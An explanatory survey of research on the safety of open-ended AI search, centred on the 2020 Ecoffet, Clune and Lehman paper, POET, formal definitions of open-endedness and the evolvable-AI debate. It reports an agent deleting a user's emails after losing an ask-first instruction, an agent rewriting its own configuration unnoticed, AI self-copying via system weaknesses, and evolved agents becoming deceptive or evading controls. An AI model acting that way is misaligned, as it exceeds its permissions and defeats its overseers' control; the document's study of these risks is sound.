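# Safety of Open-Ended AI: The 2020 Paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman and What Followed

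## What open-ended search is and where the paper came from

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods meant to keep producing new and varied results indefinitely. The usual model is biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for billions of years without a set goal. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued that AI systems built this way raise safety problems of their own, because it is unclear whether anyone can steer such a search without losing the creativity that makes it useful. They wanted researchers to study the problem in small, low-stakes systems before anyone builds a powerful one.

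Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman did the work at Uber's AI group and posted the paper in June 2020. It appeared that July in the proceedings of the Conference on Artificial Life, which met online (pages 27–35, MIT Press). Artificial life researchers try to reproduce lifelike processes, especially evolution, in software. They had worked on open-endedness for decades, mostly apart from mainstream machine learning. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first paper to explore how open-ended search interacts with the problems and concepts of AI safety, though they acknowledged that a few earlier authors had touched on the general worry.

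### Directed and open-ended search

Most machine learning is directed search. A researcher writes an objective, a formula that scores how well a system does, and an optimiser adjusts the system's parameters to raise the score. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier trains it for accuracy, so the objective is nearly the same as what they want.

In an open-ended search, the researcher sets up conditions, such as a rule about which candidates may reproduce, and hopes that they lead to something interesting. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term whether the search relies on evolution or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks). They focus on searches that produce agents, meaning programs that act in some environment.

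An early example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray started with a single hand-written program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and occasional errors altered their code. Ray set no fitness function (a formula for which programs should survive). In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he reported that several kinds of program evolved that nobody had designed. Parasites, which relied on other programs to reproduce, appeared first. Then came hosts with immunity, parasites that got round the immunity, and "hyper-parasites" that used the parasites for their own reproduction and drove them extinct.

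Ray also took what now looks like an early safety precaution. He ran the programs only on a simulated computer with its own machine language, because self-copying code that evolved on real machines might turn into viruses that are very hard to eradicate. This precaution did not stop parasites from evolving, and was not meant to.

Novelty search, which Lehman invented with the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, applies the idea outside simulated ecosystems as a general algorithm. It ignores performance and favours solutions that behave most differently from those in an archive of earlier ones. The researcher has to define "different", for instance by choosing how to measure the distance between two robots' gaits. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) reported in *Open-endedness* that when they ran it on simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, walking evolved, and the gaits were on average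 significantly better than those from a search that selected for walking directly. They explain that the stepping stones to a good solution often don't resemble it, so a search that keeps only improvements discards them.

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) made performance a criterion again with MAP-Elites. This algorithm divides the possible solutions into a grid of niches (for robots, say, one cell for each combination of height and weight) and keeps the best solution found so far in each. It repeatedly copies a random solution from the grid, alters the copy, works out which cell the copy belongs in, and stores it if that cell is empty or the copy outperforms the solution already there.

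Both methods eventually stop finding worthwhile solutions because, for example, there are only so many useful ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues concluded that a fully open-ended system must also generate new problems, just as the evolution of trees made giraffes possible.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an algorithm that does this on a small scale; Clune and Stanley were its senior authors. POET pairs two-dimensional obstacle courses with two-legged walkers, each controlled by a neural network, and starts from one flat course and one untrained walker. It then cycles through three jobs:

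- It alters existing courses at random to make new ones. It discards a new course if it is too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries walkers out on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor takes over.

The third job matters because a skill learned on one course can help a walker that is stuck on another. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had generated and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and trained new walkers directly on them. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a course counts as solved only at 230 or above. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. The comparison favours POET because it uses courses that POET had already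 solved, but a second control, which built up to POET's challenges step by step, also failed on many of them.

POET is a fair example of how much a designer decides in such a system. Wang and colleagues chose the kinds of obstacle, their maximum sizes and the rules for admitting a course, but not the courses themselves or the gaits.

### Why machine learning took an interest

By 2020, machine-learning researchers were automating parts of their own work, such as designing neural network architectures. Ecoffet and colleagues saw the logical end of this trend as a search that runs its own AI research programme. They argued that such a search could hardly be directed, because it is so difficult to predict how valuable a new idea will turn out to be. For many years, for example, the AI community did not know what deep neural networks could do.

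Two earlier pieces had made the case for open-endedness at length, and both touched on safety. The 2017 essay by Stanley and colleagues presented it as a neglected grand challenge. They pointed out that evolution on Earth resembles a single run of an algorithm that invented all of nature, including human intelligence, and that nobody knew how to write an algorithm nearly as powerful. Their one short passage on safety is hopeful. Value alignment, the task of giving a powerful AI an objective that captures human values, seems to require expressing those values mathematically. Stanley and colleagues suggested that it might be easier to work out what environment would lead such values to evolve, such as an artificial world where gentle cooperation flourishes.

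Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) went further and proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would produce general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as people) by learning almost everything that researchers now design by hand. The proposal has three parts: searching for architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and automatically generating the environments in which agents learn. POET was a first step toward the third. Clune noted that an AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended, since it could be set to stop once its product passes a Turing test. An open-ended algorithm could also produce endless new music without ever producing general AI. But Clune thought the two projects were closely related, and guessed that AI-generating algorithms were somewhat more likely than hand-building to produce general AI first.

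Clune raised much stronger safety concerns than the 2017 essay did. The approach is, by definition, an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to our own. Clune thought a sudden jump was possible, though unlikely any time soon. If it happened, the first person to succeed might only find out afterwards. The designer would also have less control over the resulting AI's values than someone who builds an AI piece by piece, and would probably understand it less well. Agents in a simulated world modelled on nature "red in tooth and claw" could become violent and deceptive because that would help them win. If people believed, rightly or wrongly, that such worlds were also the fastest route to such intelligence, they would have a reason to use them. Clune called for safety research specific to AI-generating algorithms, and defended publishing the idea by arguing that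 society would be better prepared if it knew the risks.

The hopeful passage and the worried one both assume that the environment in which agents evolve shapes what they value. Stanley and colleagues imagined a designer who gets gentle agents by choosing a gentle environment, while Clune imagined one who chooses a harsh environment because it works, or who doesn't notice what the chosen incentives encourage. Neither piece offered an experiment to test how far a designer's choice of environment determines the outcome. Clune and Lehman took up a similar question with Ecoffet a year later. The 2020 paper's claim to be first is best read narrowly, because Clune had already stated several of the worries. It added an attempt to connect them with the concepts of AI safety research and turn them into a list of things to test.

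### A formal definition

The 2020 paper describes open-ended search by its aims and examples. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues gave a precise definition in a 2024 Google DeepMind position paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, which defines open-endedness by how a system's output looks to an observer.

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, anything from obstacle courses to scientific papers. The observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then predicts a later artifact, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ ] denotes the average over any randomness. The system has to meet two conditions.

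**Novelty.** For an observer who stops learning at any time t, whatever later artifact one picks, a still less predictable one comes after it:

for all t and all T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

**Learnability.** An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given later artifact better than one who has seen less:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

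Suppose a system produces one artifact a day, and an observer who stops studying the system on day 10 has a loss of 2.0 on the day 20 artifact and 3.0 on the day 30 artifact. The rise from 2.0 to 3.0 is an example of novelty. A second observer, who keeps studying until day 20, has a loss of only 1.5 on the day 30 artifact. The drop from 3.0 to 1.5 on the same artifact is an example of learnability. These three invented numbers can only illustrate the definition, because its conditions have to hold at every point in the sequence.

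Each condition rules out a kind of noise. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because nothing new appears once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the novelty continues, but the learnability condition fails because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system meets the definition depends on who is observing it and for how long. A Go program that fascinates experts may stop being learnable for an average player who can no longer understand its moves. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a time horizon. They count POET as open-ended for a human observer but expect it to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain the obstacle settings allow. By their account, a language model trained on a fixed dataset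 isn't open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset, but they expect that language models combined with open-ended algorithms could be.

Hughes and colleagues' 2024 definition depends on what a system produces, whereas the distinction Ecoffet and colleagues drew in 2020 depends on how the designer sets up the search. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. They count it as open-ended because its successive strategies kept surprising experts, who could still learn from them. But AlphaGo was trained towards one stated objective, winning at Go, so it looks like directed search in the 2020 sense. The argument that open-ended search is hard to control because its designer states no direct objective may therefore not apply to every system that meets the 2024 definition.

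### Three kinds of safety problem

Ecoffet and colleagues used a classification of AI safety problems that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini published on DeepMind's safety research blog in 2018. It sorts the ways an AI system can depart from its designer's intentions into problems of specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also uses these three categories. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the categories with a robot vacuum cleaner.

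A specification problem is a gap between the designer's intended goal and the behaviour that optimisation produces. If a robot vacuum is rewarded for the dirt it collects, it might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, earning a high reward while the floor stays dirty.

Robustness problems arise when conditions change. A vacuum that never encountered a vase in training may break one because it hasn't learned that vases are fragile. Its reward may have been sensible for the rooms where it trained.

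Assurance is about understanding a system and keeping control of it. The vacuum's owner, for example, should be able to tell why it does what it does, and to switch it off easily and safely if something goes wrong.

The vacuum's designer wants a clean floor and the reward counts dirt, so it is fairly clear which two things to compare. Open-ended search allows more mismatches, because what the designer wants, what the program selects for and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. Ecoffet and colleagues based their case on these differences.

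## Why open-ended search may be harder to control, and whether that is a separate problem

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of aims. The ideal objective is what the designer wants. The explicit incentives are the selection or optimisation pressure that the designer programs. If the resulting agents can learn, the agent incentives are what those agents in effect pursue. Safety is part of the ideal objective even if nobody writes it down, since someone building general AI presumably wants to avoid hurting anyone.

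### From the designer's goal to the agent's

If the explicit incentives leave out part of the ideal objective, a search can satisfy them without doing what the designer wanted, as with the vacuum that earned its reward from dirt in its own bag. This specification problem also occurs in directed search.

Explicit incentives and agent incentives differ because agents that learn acquire drives of their own. A search favours any drive that correlates with success in the conditions where the agents develop. When conditions change, the drive can persist after it stops being useful, which is a robustness problem. Such drives also create an assurance problem, because the designer didn't write them and may be unable to tell what they are or whether the agent is indifferent to being shut down.

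The main difference from directed search lies in the step from the ideal objective to the explicit incentives. In directed search the incentive simply translates the goal, as with the image classifier. In open-ended search, Ecoffet and colleagues write, the incentive is often a "speculative hypothesis" about which conditions will lead to something good. POET shows this in part. Its designers wanted walkers that could handle difficult and varied terrain, but their rule for admitting new courses rewards no gait at all. They were betting that a supply of unusual, moderately hard courses would lead to skilled walkers. (Each walker still trains for a score on its own course, so POET mixes the two approaches.)

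This makes the designer's job more like regulating an economy than designing a product. A product designer who finds a flaw can change the product, but a regulator who dislikes what companies make can usually only change the rules and then guess how the companies will respond. Ecoffet and colleagues also compare the job to allocating research funds or designing an online game with a huge number of players.

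The 2020 paper leaves open how badly such guesses will turn out. In a system whose parts keep adapting to one another, a small change at the start can have effects that nobody can predict. But a search may also tend to reach the same high-level outcomes from many starting points, and a designer could exploit those regularities.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, and progress suffers. The comparison explains why someone might expect control to reduce creativity, but it covers only the extremes, and a few well-chosen restrictions might reduce it very little.

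### Evolution as a case study

The 2020 paper's main example is biological evolution, which Ecoffet and colleagues treat as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Researchers who hope to reach general AI through open-ended search take evolution as their model.

In biological evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. That incentive does not specify intelligence, let alone benevolence, yet human intelligence appeared on one branch of life.

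The agent incentives are human desires. Hunger made our ancestors eat, and sexual desire made them reproduce. But Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. People still pursue what once correlated with reproductive success, even where it no longer does.

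Safety researchers often cite this as a warning, because the search selected for one thing and produced agents that want another. Ecoffet and colleagues, more unusually, see value in it. Reason evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but people now use it to work out where their desires came from, to question them, and to build institutions with other aims. A society that cared only about reproduction would have no use for much of what people value, such as creativity, love and justice. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans went beyond evolution's incentive. If a designer's explicit incentives are only a rough guess at how to reach the ideal objective, it may even be desirable for the agents to go beyond them too.

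This conflicts with the usual aim of safety research, which is to match an AI's goals to ours, for instance by modelling human preferences and training the AI to satisfy the model. That aim rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and goals are independent. An arbitrarily powerful agent could therefore pursue an arbitrarily pointless goal. The standard example is a superintelligence that turns all the planet's resources into paperclips, even though it can understand how trivial this is. If such an agent is possible, a small error in its goal could be disastrous, and nobody should count on the agent to reject that goal.

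The thesis concerns which agents are possible, so a species that revised its goals doesn't refute it. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that someone could probably build a powerful agent with a meaningless goal, but they question the assumption that an agent will stick rigidly to one objective. The thesis also weakens the case for relying on transcendence, because if capability and goals are independent, an agent that outgrows its original incentive could end up with almost any goal.

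### Whether other agents would diverge in a good direction

Human evolution is a single case, and the people judging it are the ones who benefited. We approve of where the divergence led because it produced our values. The species that humans have driven extinct fared worse. In the argument about AI, people take evolution's place and the AI is what diverges.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares asks readers to imagine an offer: they die, and something that spreads their genes as efficiently as possible replaces them. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to find the idea abhorrent. An AI might care as little about our wishes as we do about genetic fitness. Soares thinks that even a partial overlap between its goals and ours would help little, because small mismatches grow once a powerful system leaves its training conditions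 and starts optimising in earnest. He grants that this claim is more debatable than the one about humans.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats the same evolutionary history as a success for the search. Measured by the number of copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, despite using birth control.

So people can read the same facts as a welcome divergence, a warning, or hardly a divergence at all, depending on which objective they assign to a process that had none. Ecoffet and colleagues assign it the objective of beneficial intelligence, and they do so knowing the outcome. The case shows that a search can produce agents whose goals differ from its explicit incentive, but a designer can learn very little from it about which goals the next such agents would have.

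Ecoffet and colleagues mention one reason other agents might come to share our values. If moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are objectively correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same conclusions as people. They note that moral realism is debated. Even if it is true, an agent might work out what is right and have no motivation to do it.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, and that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Intelligent aliens would therefore plausibly share our selfishness and hunger for power, unless they had completely left their evolutionary origins behind. But Boudry and Friederich don't think this applies directly to AI, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. If they are right, how selfish an evolved AI becomes depends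 a lot on the kind of selection its designer sets up.

Evolution may also be a poor model for AI development. Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the analogy holds only if an automated search does most of the designing, as evolution did with the brain. He expected people to write the central learning algorithm themselves and use a search, at most, to adjust its settings. Automated design suits programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they take a lot of compute to run and, in his view, rest on fairly simple principles.

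If Byrnes is right, the case study applies mainly to the most ambitious projects, such as Clune's AI-generating algorithms. It applies less well to the approach that Hughes and colleagues favour, in which a language model proposes changes and judges which results are interesting. Such a model has already learned a good deal about what people find interesting, whereas evolution started without that knowledge.

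### A difference in kind or in difficulty

In September 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*. He thought the problems were reasonable to work on, but doubted that they were new. He expected the necessary work to look very similar to the work needed if general AI came from deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding them. He thought open-ended search brought "differences in difficulty" but no new type of problem.

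Shah's objection is strong on agent incentives. Any powerful training process might produce a system that pursues its own goals, which is called mesa-optimisation. Shah had already written in the Alignment Newsletter (*AN #63*, 2019) that Clune's proposal closely mirrored this, except that Clune intended the search to produce a powerful optimiser.

Indirectness is also a matter of degree. When companies train language models to predict the next word of a text, they too are creating conditions that they hope will produce useful abilities, more than they are turning their goal into a training objective.

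Shah's own summary contains the best candidate for a real difference, though. He describes the main new issue as how far designers could steer such a search, even if they knew what outcome they wanted. A designer with a perfect formula for the ideal objective could at least use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, but in an open-ended search would still have to find out which incentives and environments lead there. That gives researchers a separate question to study, even if the harms are familiar. It is close to the suggestion Shah liked most, which was to study how environments shape the agents that develop in them. He wanted to know, for example, what kind of environment makes agents trained in it risk-averse, and thought the answers would help with ordinary reinforcement learning as well.

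Hughes and colleagues take a position somewhere between these two. They say that guiding an open-ended system is harder than directing a single reinforcement-learning agent, because the system often has no well-defined objective to modify and is increasingly unpredictable by design. But they also describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, and hope to borrow methods that keep reinforcement-learning agents safe while they explore.

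They argue most firmly that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the solutions may depend on the system's design. They add that the same work would make these systems more useful. For example, a search through all of mathematics that nobody can direct may end up producing obscure theorems.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI that could extend its own standards for judging its work. The mechanism that would make such a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain, so capability and safety research should go together. Both arguments apply whether the problem is separate or a harder version of an old one, because it makes sense to work on safeguards and design together if the right safeguards depend on the design.

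In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues take the opposite view from Shah, though they don't discuss him. They say the safety challenges of open-ended AI are distinct and differ "qualitatively" from those of static or task-bounded models. They describe ordinary AI safety as concerned with a fixed objective, a bounded task and a model that changes little after testing. An open-ended system has no fixed objective to compare its behaviour with, and it may go on changing indefinitely.

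The contrast is sharpest at the extremes. Sheth and colleagues place today's systems on a continuum and say that agents with a lasting memory already show weaker versions of the same risks. That seems to be a difference in difficulty. Two of their examples concern OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's email. In one reported incident, the software condensed the agent's working memory and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent simply carried on with its task without that instruction and deleted messages from its user's inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

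The other incident is closer to what they have in mind. An OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Any earlier tests of the agent had been run with a different set of instructions.

### When a safety check expires

Sheth and colleagues try to capture this worry in a formula. Let h(T) be the harm done by artifact number T, and let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer expects from it after studying the system up to time t:

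R(t, T) = E[h(T) | what the observer knows at time t]

An artifact counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety check fails over time when

for some t < t′ < T, R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, T) > ε

Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and on day 10 an observer estimates the harm at 0.02 for the day 20 artifact and 0.3 for the day 30 artifact. The day 20 artifact is below the threshold, but that is no reason to trust the day 30 artifact.

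Read literally, the condition misses the most worrying case, in which a check expires because the day 30 artifact looks safe on day 10 but dangerous on day 25. Both estimates in the condition date from day 10, so it covers only cases where the observer can already see that the day 30 artifact looks dangerous. To cover the missing case, the formula would have to compare two estimates of the same artifact, R(10, 30) and R(25, 30).

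An open-ended system doesn't necessarily meet this condition. A program that composed endlessly surprising but harmless tunes could satisfy the formal definition of open-endedness without ever crossing the threshold. Sheth and colleagues concede that a parallel condition about alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it needs a separate notion of human values. Harm doesn't follow from those two properties alone either.

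Their argument from unpredictability has a related weakness. The novelty condition guarantees that an observer who stops learning will keep meeting less predictable artifacts. But an artifact can be unpredictable without its harmfulness being unpredictable, and a real overseer doesn't have to stop learning. Under the learnability condition, further study always makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

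The definition doesn't settle whether an overseer who keeps studying a system can keep up with it. Suppose an overseer who has studied the system until day t has a loss of T − t on the artifact of day T. This meets both conditions, and the loss on the next day's artifact is always 1. If the loss is T − t/2 instead, both conditions still hold, but the loss on the next day's artifact rises from 6 on day 10 to 51 on day 100, so the overseer falls further behind every day while still learning. Only measurements of real systems could show which case is closer to the truth.

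Learnability is not much of a safeguard. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system that advances beyond people's understanding is no longer open-ended for them, but it could still keep running.

### The claimed trade-off and the replies to critics

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call the trade-off structural but don't derive it from their definitions. Their evidence is again OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and over 5,400 add-on skills in its public registry, where a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that fast growth and poor security occurred together, but not that they had to. A better automatic scanner might have removed many of the vulnerabilities without slowing anything down. It is more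 plausible that designers face such a trade-off once they have made every improvement that sacrifices nothing, but that is true of most engineering. Ecoffet and colleagues had left open whether anyone could resolve the tension between creativity and control, whereas Sheth and colleagues assume that no one can.

Sheth and colleagues reply to three opposing views, one of which is that groups of interacting agents may regulate themselves because cooperation can emerge without being imposed. This view resembles the 2017 hope that a gentle artificial world would lead to gentle values. Sheth and colleagues answer that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in a long-running open-ended system, where group dynamics can also make failures worse. Their answer is a fair reason for doubt, but it isn't evidence that self-regulation would fail.

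They agree with the second view, that open-ended methods can make AI safer by generating varied attacks to test it with, but say that researchers still need to study how the methods themselves can fail.

The third view, and the most awkward for Sheth and colleagues, is that open-ended systems may be so hard to constrain that safety measures will either fail or destroy what makes the systems valuable. They respond that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that identifying risks early can reduce both harmful failures and heavy-handed regulation later. This only helps if somebody can act on the risks identified, which the sceptics doubt.

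## The experiments the authors proposed and what became of them

Ecoffet and colleagues wanted researchers to study controllability in "low-stakes but representative systems" before any open-ended search could produce general AI. A world of simple digital agents takes few resources to run and harms nobody when it goes wrong. Researchers can also restart it from the same point as often as necessary, which they can't do with an economy or an ecosystem.

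The proposal's weak point is its reliance on "representative" testbeds. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had in mind evolutionary and robotic testbeds, such as digital organisms and POET's walkers, but most open-ended systems of 2025 and 2026 use a language model to propose changes.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested how this affects a search. They had language models make 300 successive changes to small programs that steer an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid change so that selection could not explain the result. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The models mostly swapped details, such as "left" for "right". Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, did not converge to a comparable degree. Real systems use selection and archives,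 which may restore some variety. But a finding about how widely classical evolution searches may not hold for a search that uses a language model to make the changes.

### Replaying the tape, taming foxes and releasing toads

Some of the 2020 proposals need no computer, because evolution and human innovation are open-ended searches that have already run. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it play again, and he expected "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). If he was right, someone who recreated evolution's starting conditions could not count on getting intelligence again, let alone anything like human morality. *Anolis* lizards, which have diversified repeatedly on separate Caribbean islands, are evidence against his view.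 Ecoffet and colleagues thought the evidence too mixed for a simple conclusion.

Breeding is more encouraging. People turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Interventions in ecosystems have often gone badly, though. "Killer bees" resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were supposed to solve.

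These cases differ in who controlled reproduction. The fox breeders chose the parents of each generation, whereas the bees and toads bred on their own once they were loose. This suggests that a designer can shape the products of a search as long as people decide what reproduces. The evidence is weak because Ecoffet and colleagues give a few famous cases and no count of the interventions that worked. An AI's intentions may also be harder to recognise than tameness in a fox.

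Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested studying how people already manage risky innovation. Security researchers, for instance, try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and biodefence researchers weigh secrecy against the public's need for safety information. They also proposed studying how human morality evolved and which selection pressures would make similar values more likely in other agents. They warned that lessons from human institutions may not carry over to computational search.

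### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS about "evolvable AI". They mean AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, available in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself and control erodes. In an ecosystem, they write, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The parasites in Tierra are an example.

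They don't think breeding is safe either. Farmers selected for traits that had no bearing on their control over the animals, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. That ability may help a system deceive people and escape their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Imperfect controls could even backfire by selecting for systems that evade them, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The three therefore want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

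The philosopher Maarten Boudry, co-author of *The Selfish Machine*, thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he describes current AI as domesticated. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The three see it as edging towards an ecosystem, but Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He adds that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. If hobbyists or criminals adapt an AI for their own purposes, he regards that as selection by many human breeders, which can do harm but isn't blind evolution.

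The chess comparison doesn't prove much, because skill at programming might give a program a way to copy itself, while skill at chess doesn't. But the foxes are a problem for the opposing view, since their breeders selected for tameness, a trait closely tied to control, and got it. AI companies, however, select for both ability and obedience, and no animal breeder has pursued that combination far enough to produce animals that could outwit people.

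Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to catch. They cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They accept that evolution did not cause this, but say such copying opens the way to an ecosystem. Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that developers may see only the behaviour, and points out that animal breeders worked this way for millennia. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

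So both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous and disagree mainly about how near it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. The dispute shares some questions with the 2020 paper but isn't clearly a response to it. The reply to Boudry cites eight works, none of them the 2020 paper.

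### Forking a search

The most concrete computational proposal is a test of contingency, meaning how much outcomes depend on chance events in a search's history. A researcher runs a search up to step T, copies its complete state, and continues each copy with a different random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices). The copies share their history up to step T, so any differences between them must come from later events.

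Suppose agents in an artificial world can either share food or steal it, and a run lasts 10,000 steps. A researcher makes 50 copies of one run at step 1,000 and continues each to the end. Sharers take over in 27 copies and thieves in 23. Of 50 copies made at step 8,000, sharers take over in 49. Something between those two steps seems to have decided the outcome, so a designer who wants sharers would have to intervene before it happened. Copies made at the steps in between would show roughly when that was.

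But the early copies had 9,000 steps in which to diverge and the late copies had only 2,000. To test whether this explains the difference, the researcher can run the late copies for 9,000 steps too. If sharers still dominate in 48 of them, the outcome has become hard to reverse. If the number falls to 30, the late copies hadn't had enough time to change.

Biologists already run experiments like this, called replay experiments, with microbes, which they can freeze and later revive. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes the best-known case. A population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate, and replays from frozen samples showed that earlier mutations had made this more likely. Researchers have also replayed evolution in Avida, a digital world of self-copying programs. In one experiment, a single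 harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving a form of learning by 64 percentage points. The mutation occurred 26 steps before the learning appeared in the line of descent.

Ferguson and Lalejini then applied the method to a search for a useful program, one that classifies a number as small, large or neither. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs for up to 200 generations, and only three produced a perfect solution. They restarted each of those three populations 100 times from every generation up to its success.

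In one of the three populations, the best program's score rose to 75% at generation 28 and then stayed there for a while. At generation 39, the share of replays that went on to succeed jumped from 1% to 40%. The best score had not changed, and the main line of descent had no mutation then, so the cause is still unknown. The perfect solution appeared at generation 75. In another population, the chance of success fell substantially at times as the population evolved.

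Ferguson and Lalejini were trying to understand evolutionary search, not studying safety, but their result matters for anyone who hopes to monitor such a search. If the outcome had been dangerous, a person watching the scores could not have told that it had just become forty times as likely.

Replays could not have provided a timely warning, though, because they take longer than letting the original run finish and are informative only after the outcome has occurred at least once. They also take a lot of computation, with more than 36,000 replays required for these three short runs. Nobody yet knows whether the factors that make an outcome likely in one population also make it likely in another population or in a different system.

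The answer also depends on what the researcher compares. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), a set of 914 tiny self-copying programs competed in one Avida population. More than half the time, the winner was one of the three fittest at the start, so chance mattered, but starting fitness also had a large influence. A safety researcher would have to choose a measure that reflects harm, since two runs can produce very different code that is equally dangerous.

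For searches that use language models, the available evidence comes from comparing separate runs. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model evolve programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War. Each new program had to beat all the earlier champions. Over many rounds, the programs from independent runs became more alike in behaviour and better against human-written opponents they had not trained on. Ecoffet and colleagues hoped a designer could exploit this sort of regularity. Kumar and colleagues compare the growing similarity to convergent evolution in nature, but the results of Gurkan and colleagues suggest that the language model's biases might contribute. Repeating the experiment with random mutation would help separate the two explanations, though it would be much slower.

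Other systems may depend more on their history. *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (2026), an analysis of AI-driven research systems, treats large gaps between the scores of repeated runs as a sign that the runs have settled into distinct "basins", and calls for extra runs when this happens. It also explains that a system's starting material keeps influencing what the model generates only while some of it still reaches the model's context, the text the model works from. That influence usually weakens as better candidates replace the early ones.

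### Learning which incentives to set

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a second experiment to test how far anyone could steer an open-ended search if they knew exactly what they wanted. They suggested training a controller, a program that receives a fully specified goal and chooses the explicit incentives for the search.

In the food-sharing world, the goal might be that at least 80% of agents share at step 10,000. The controller sets the food supply, the penalty for stealing and the rule for who may reproduce. The researcher runs the whole search with those settings, measures what percentage of agents share, and uses the result to improve the controller. After many rounds, the researcher gives the controller goals it was not trained on, such as a world with equal numbers of sharers and thieves. If the controller reaches them reliably, the search is steerable, at least in that world.

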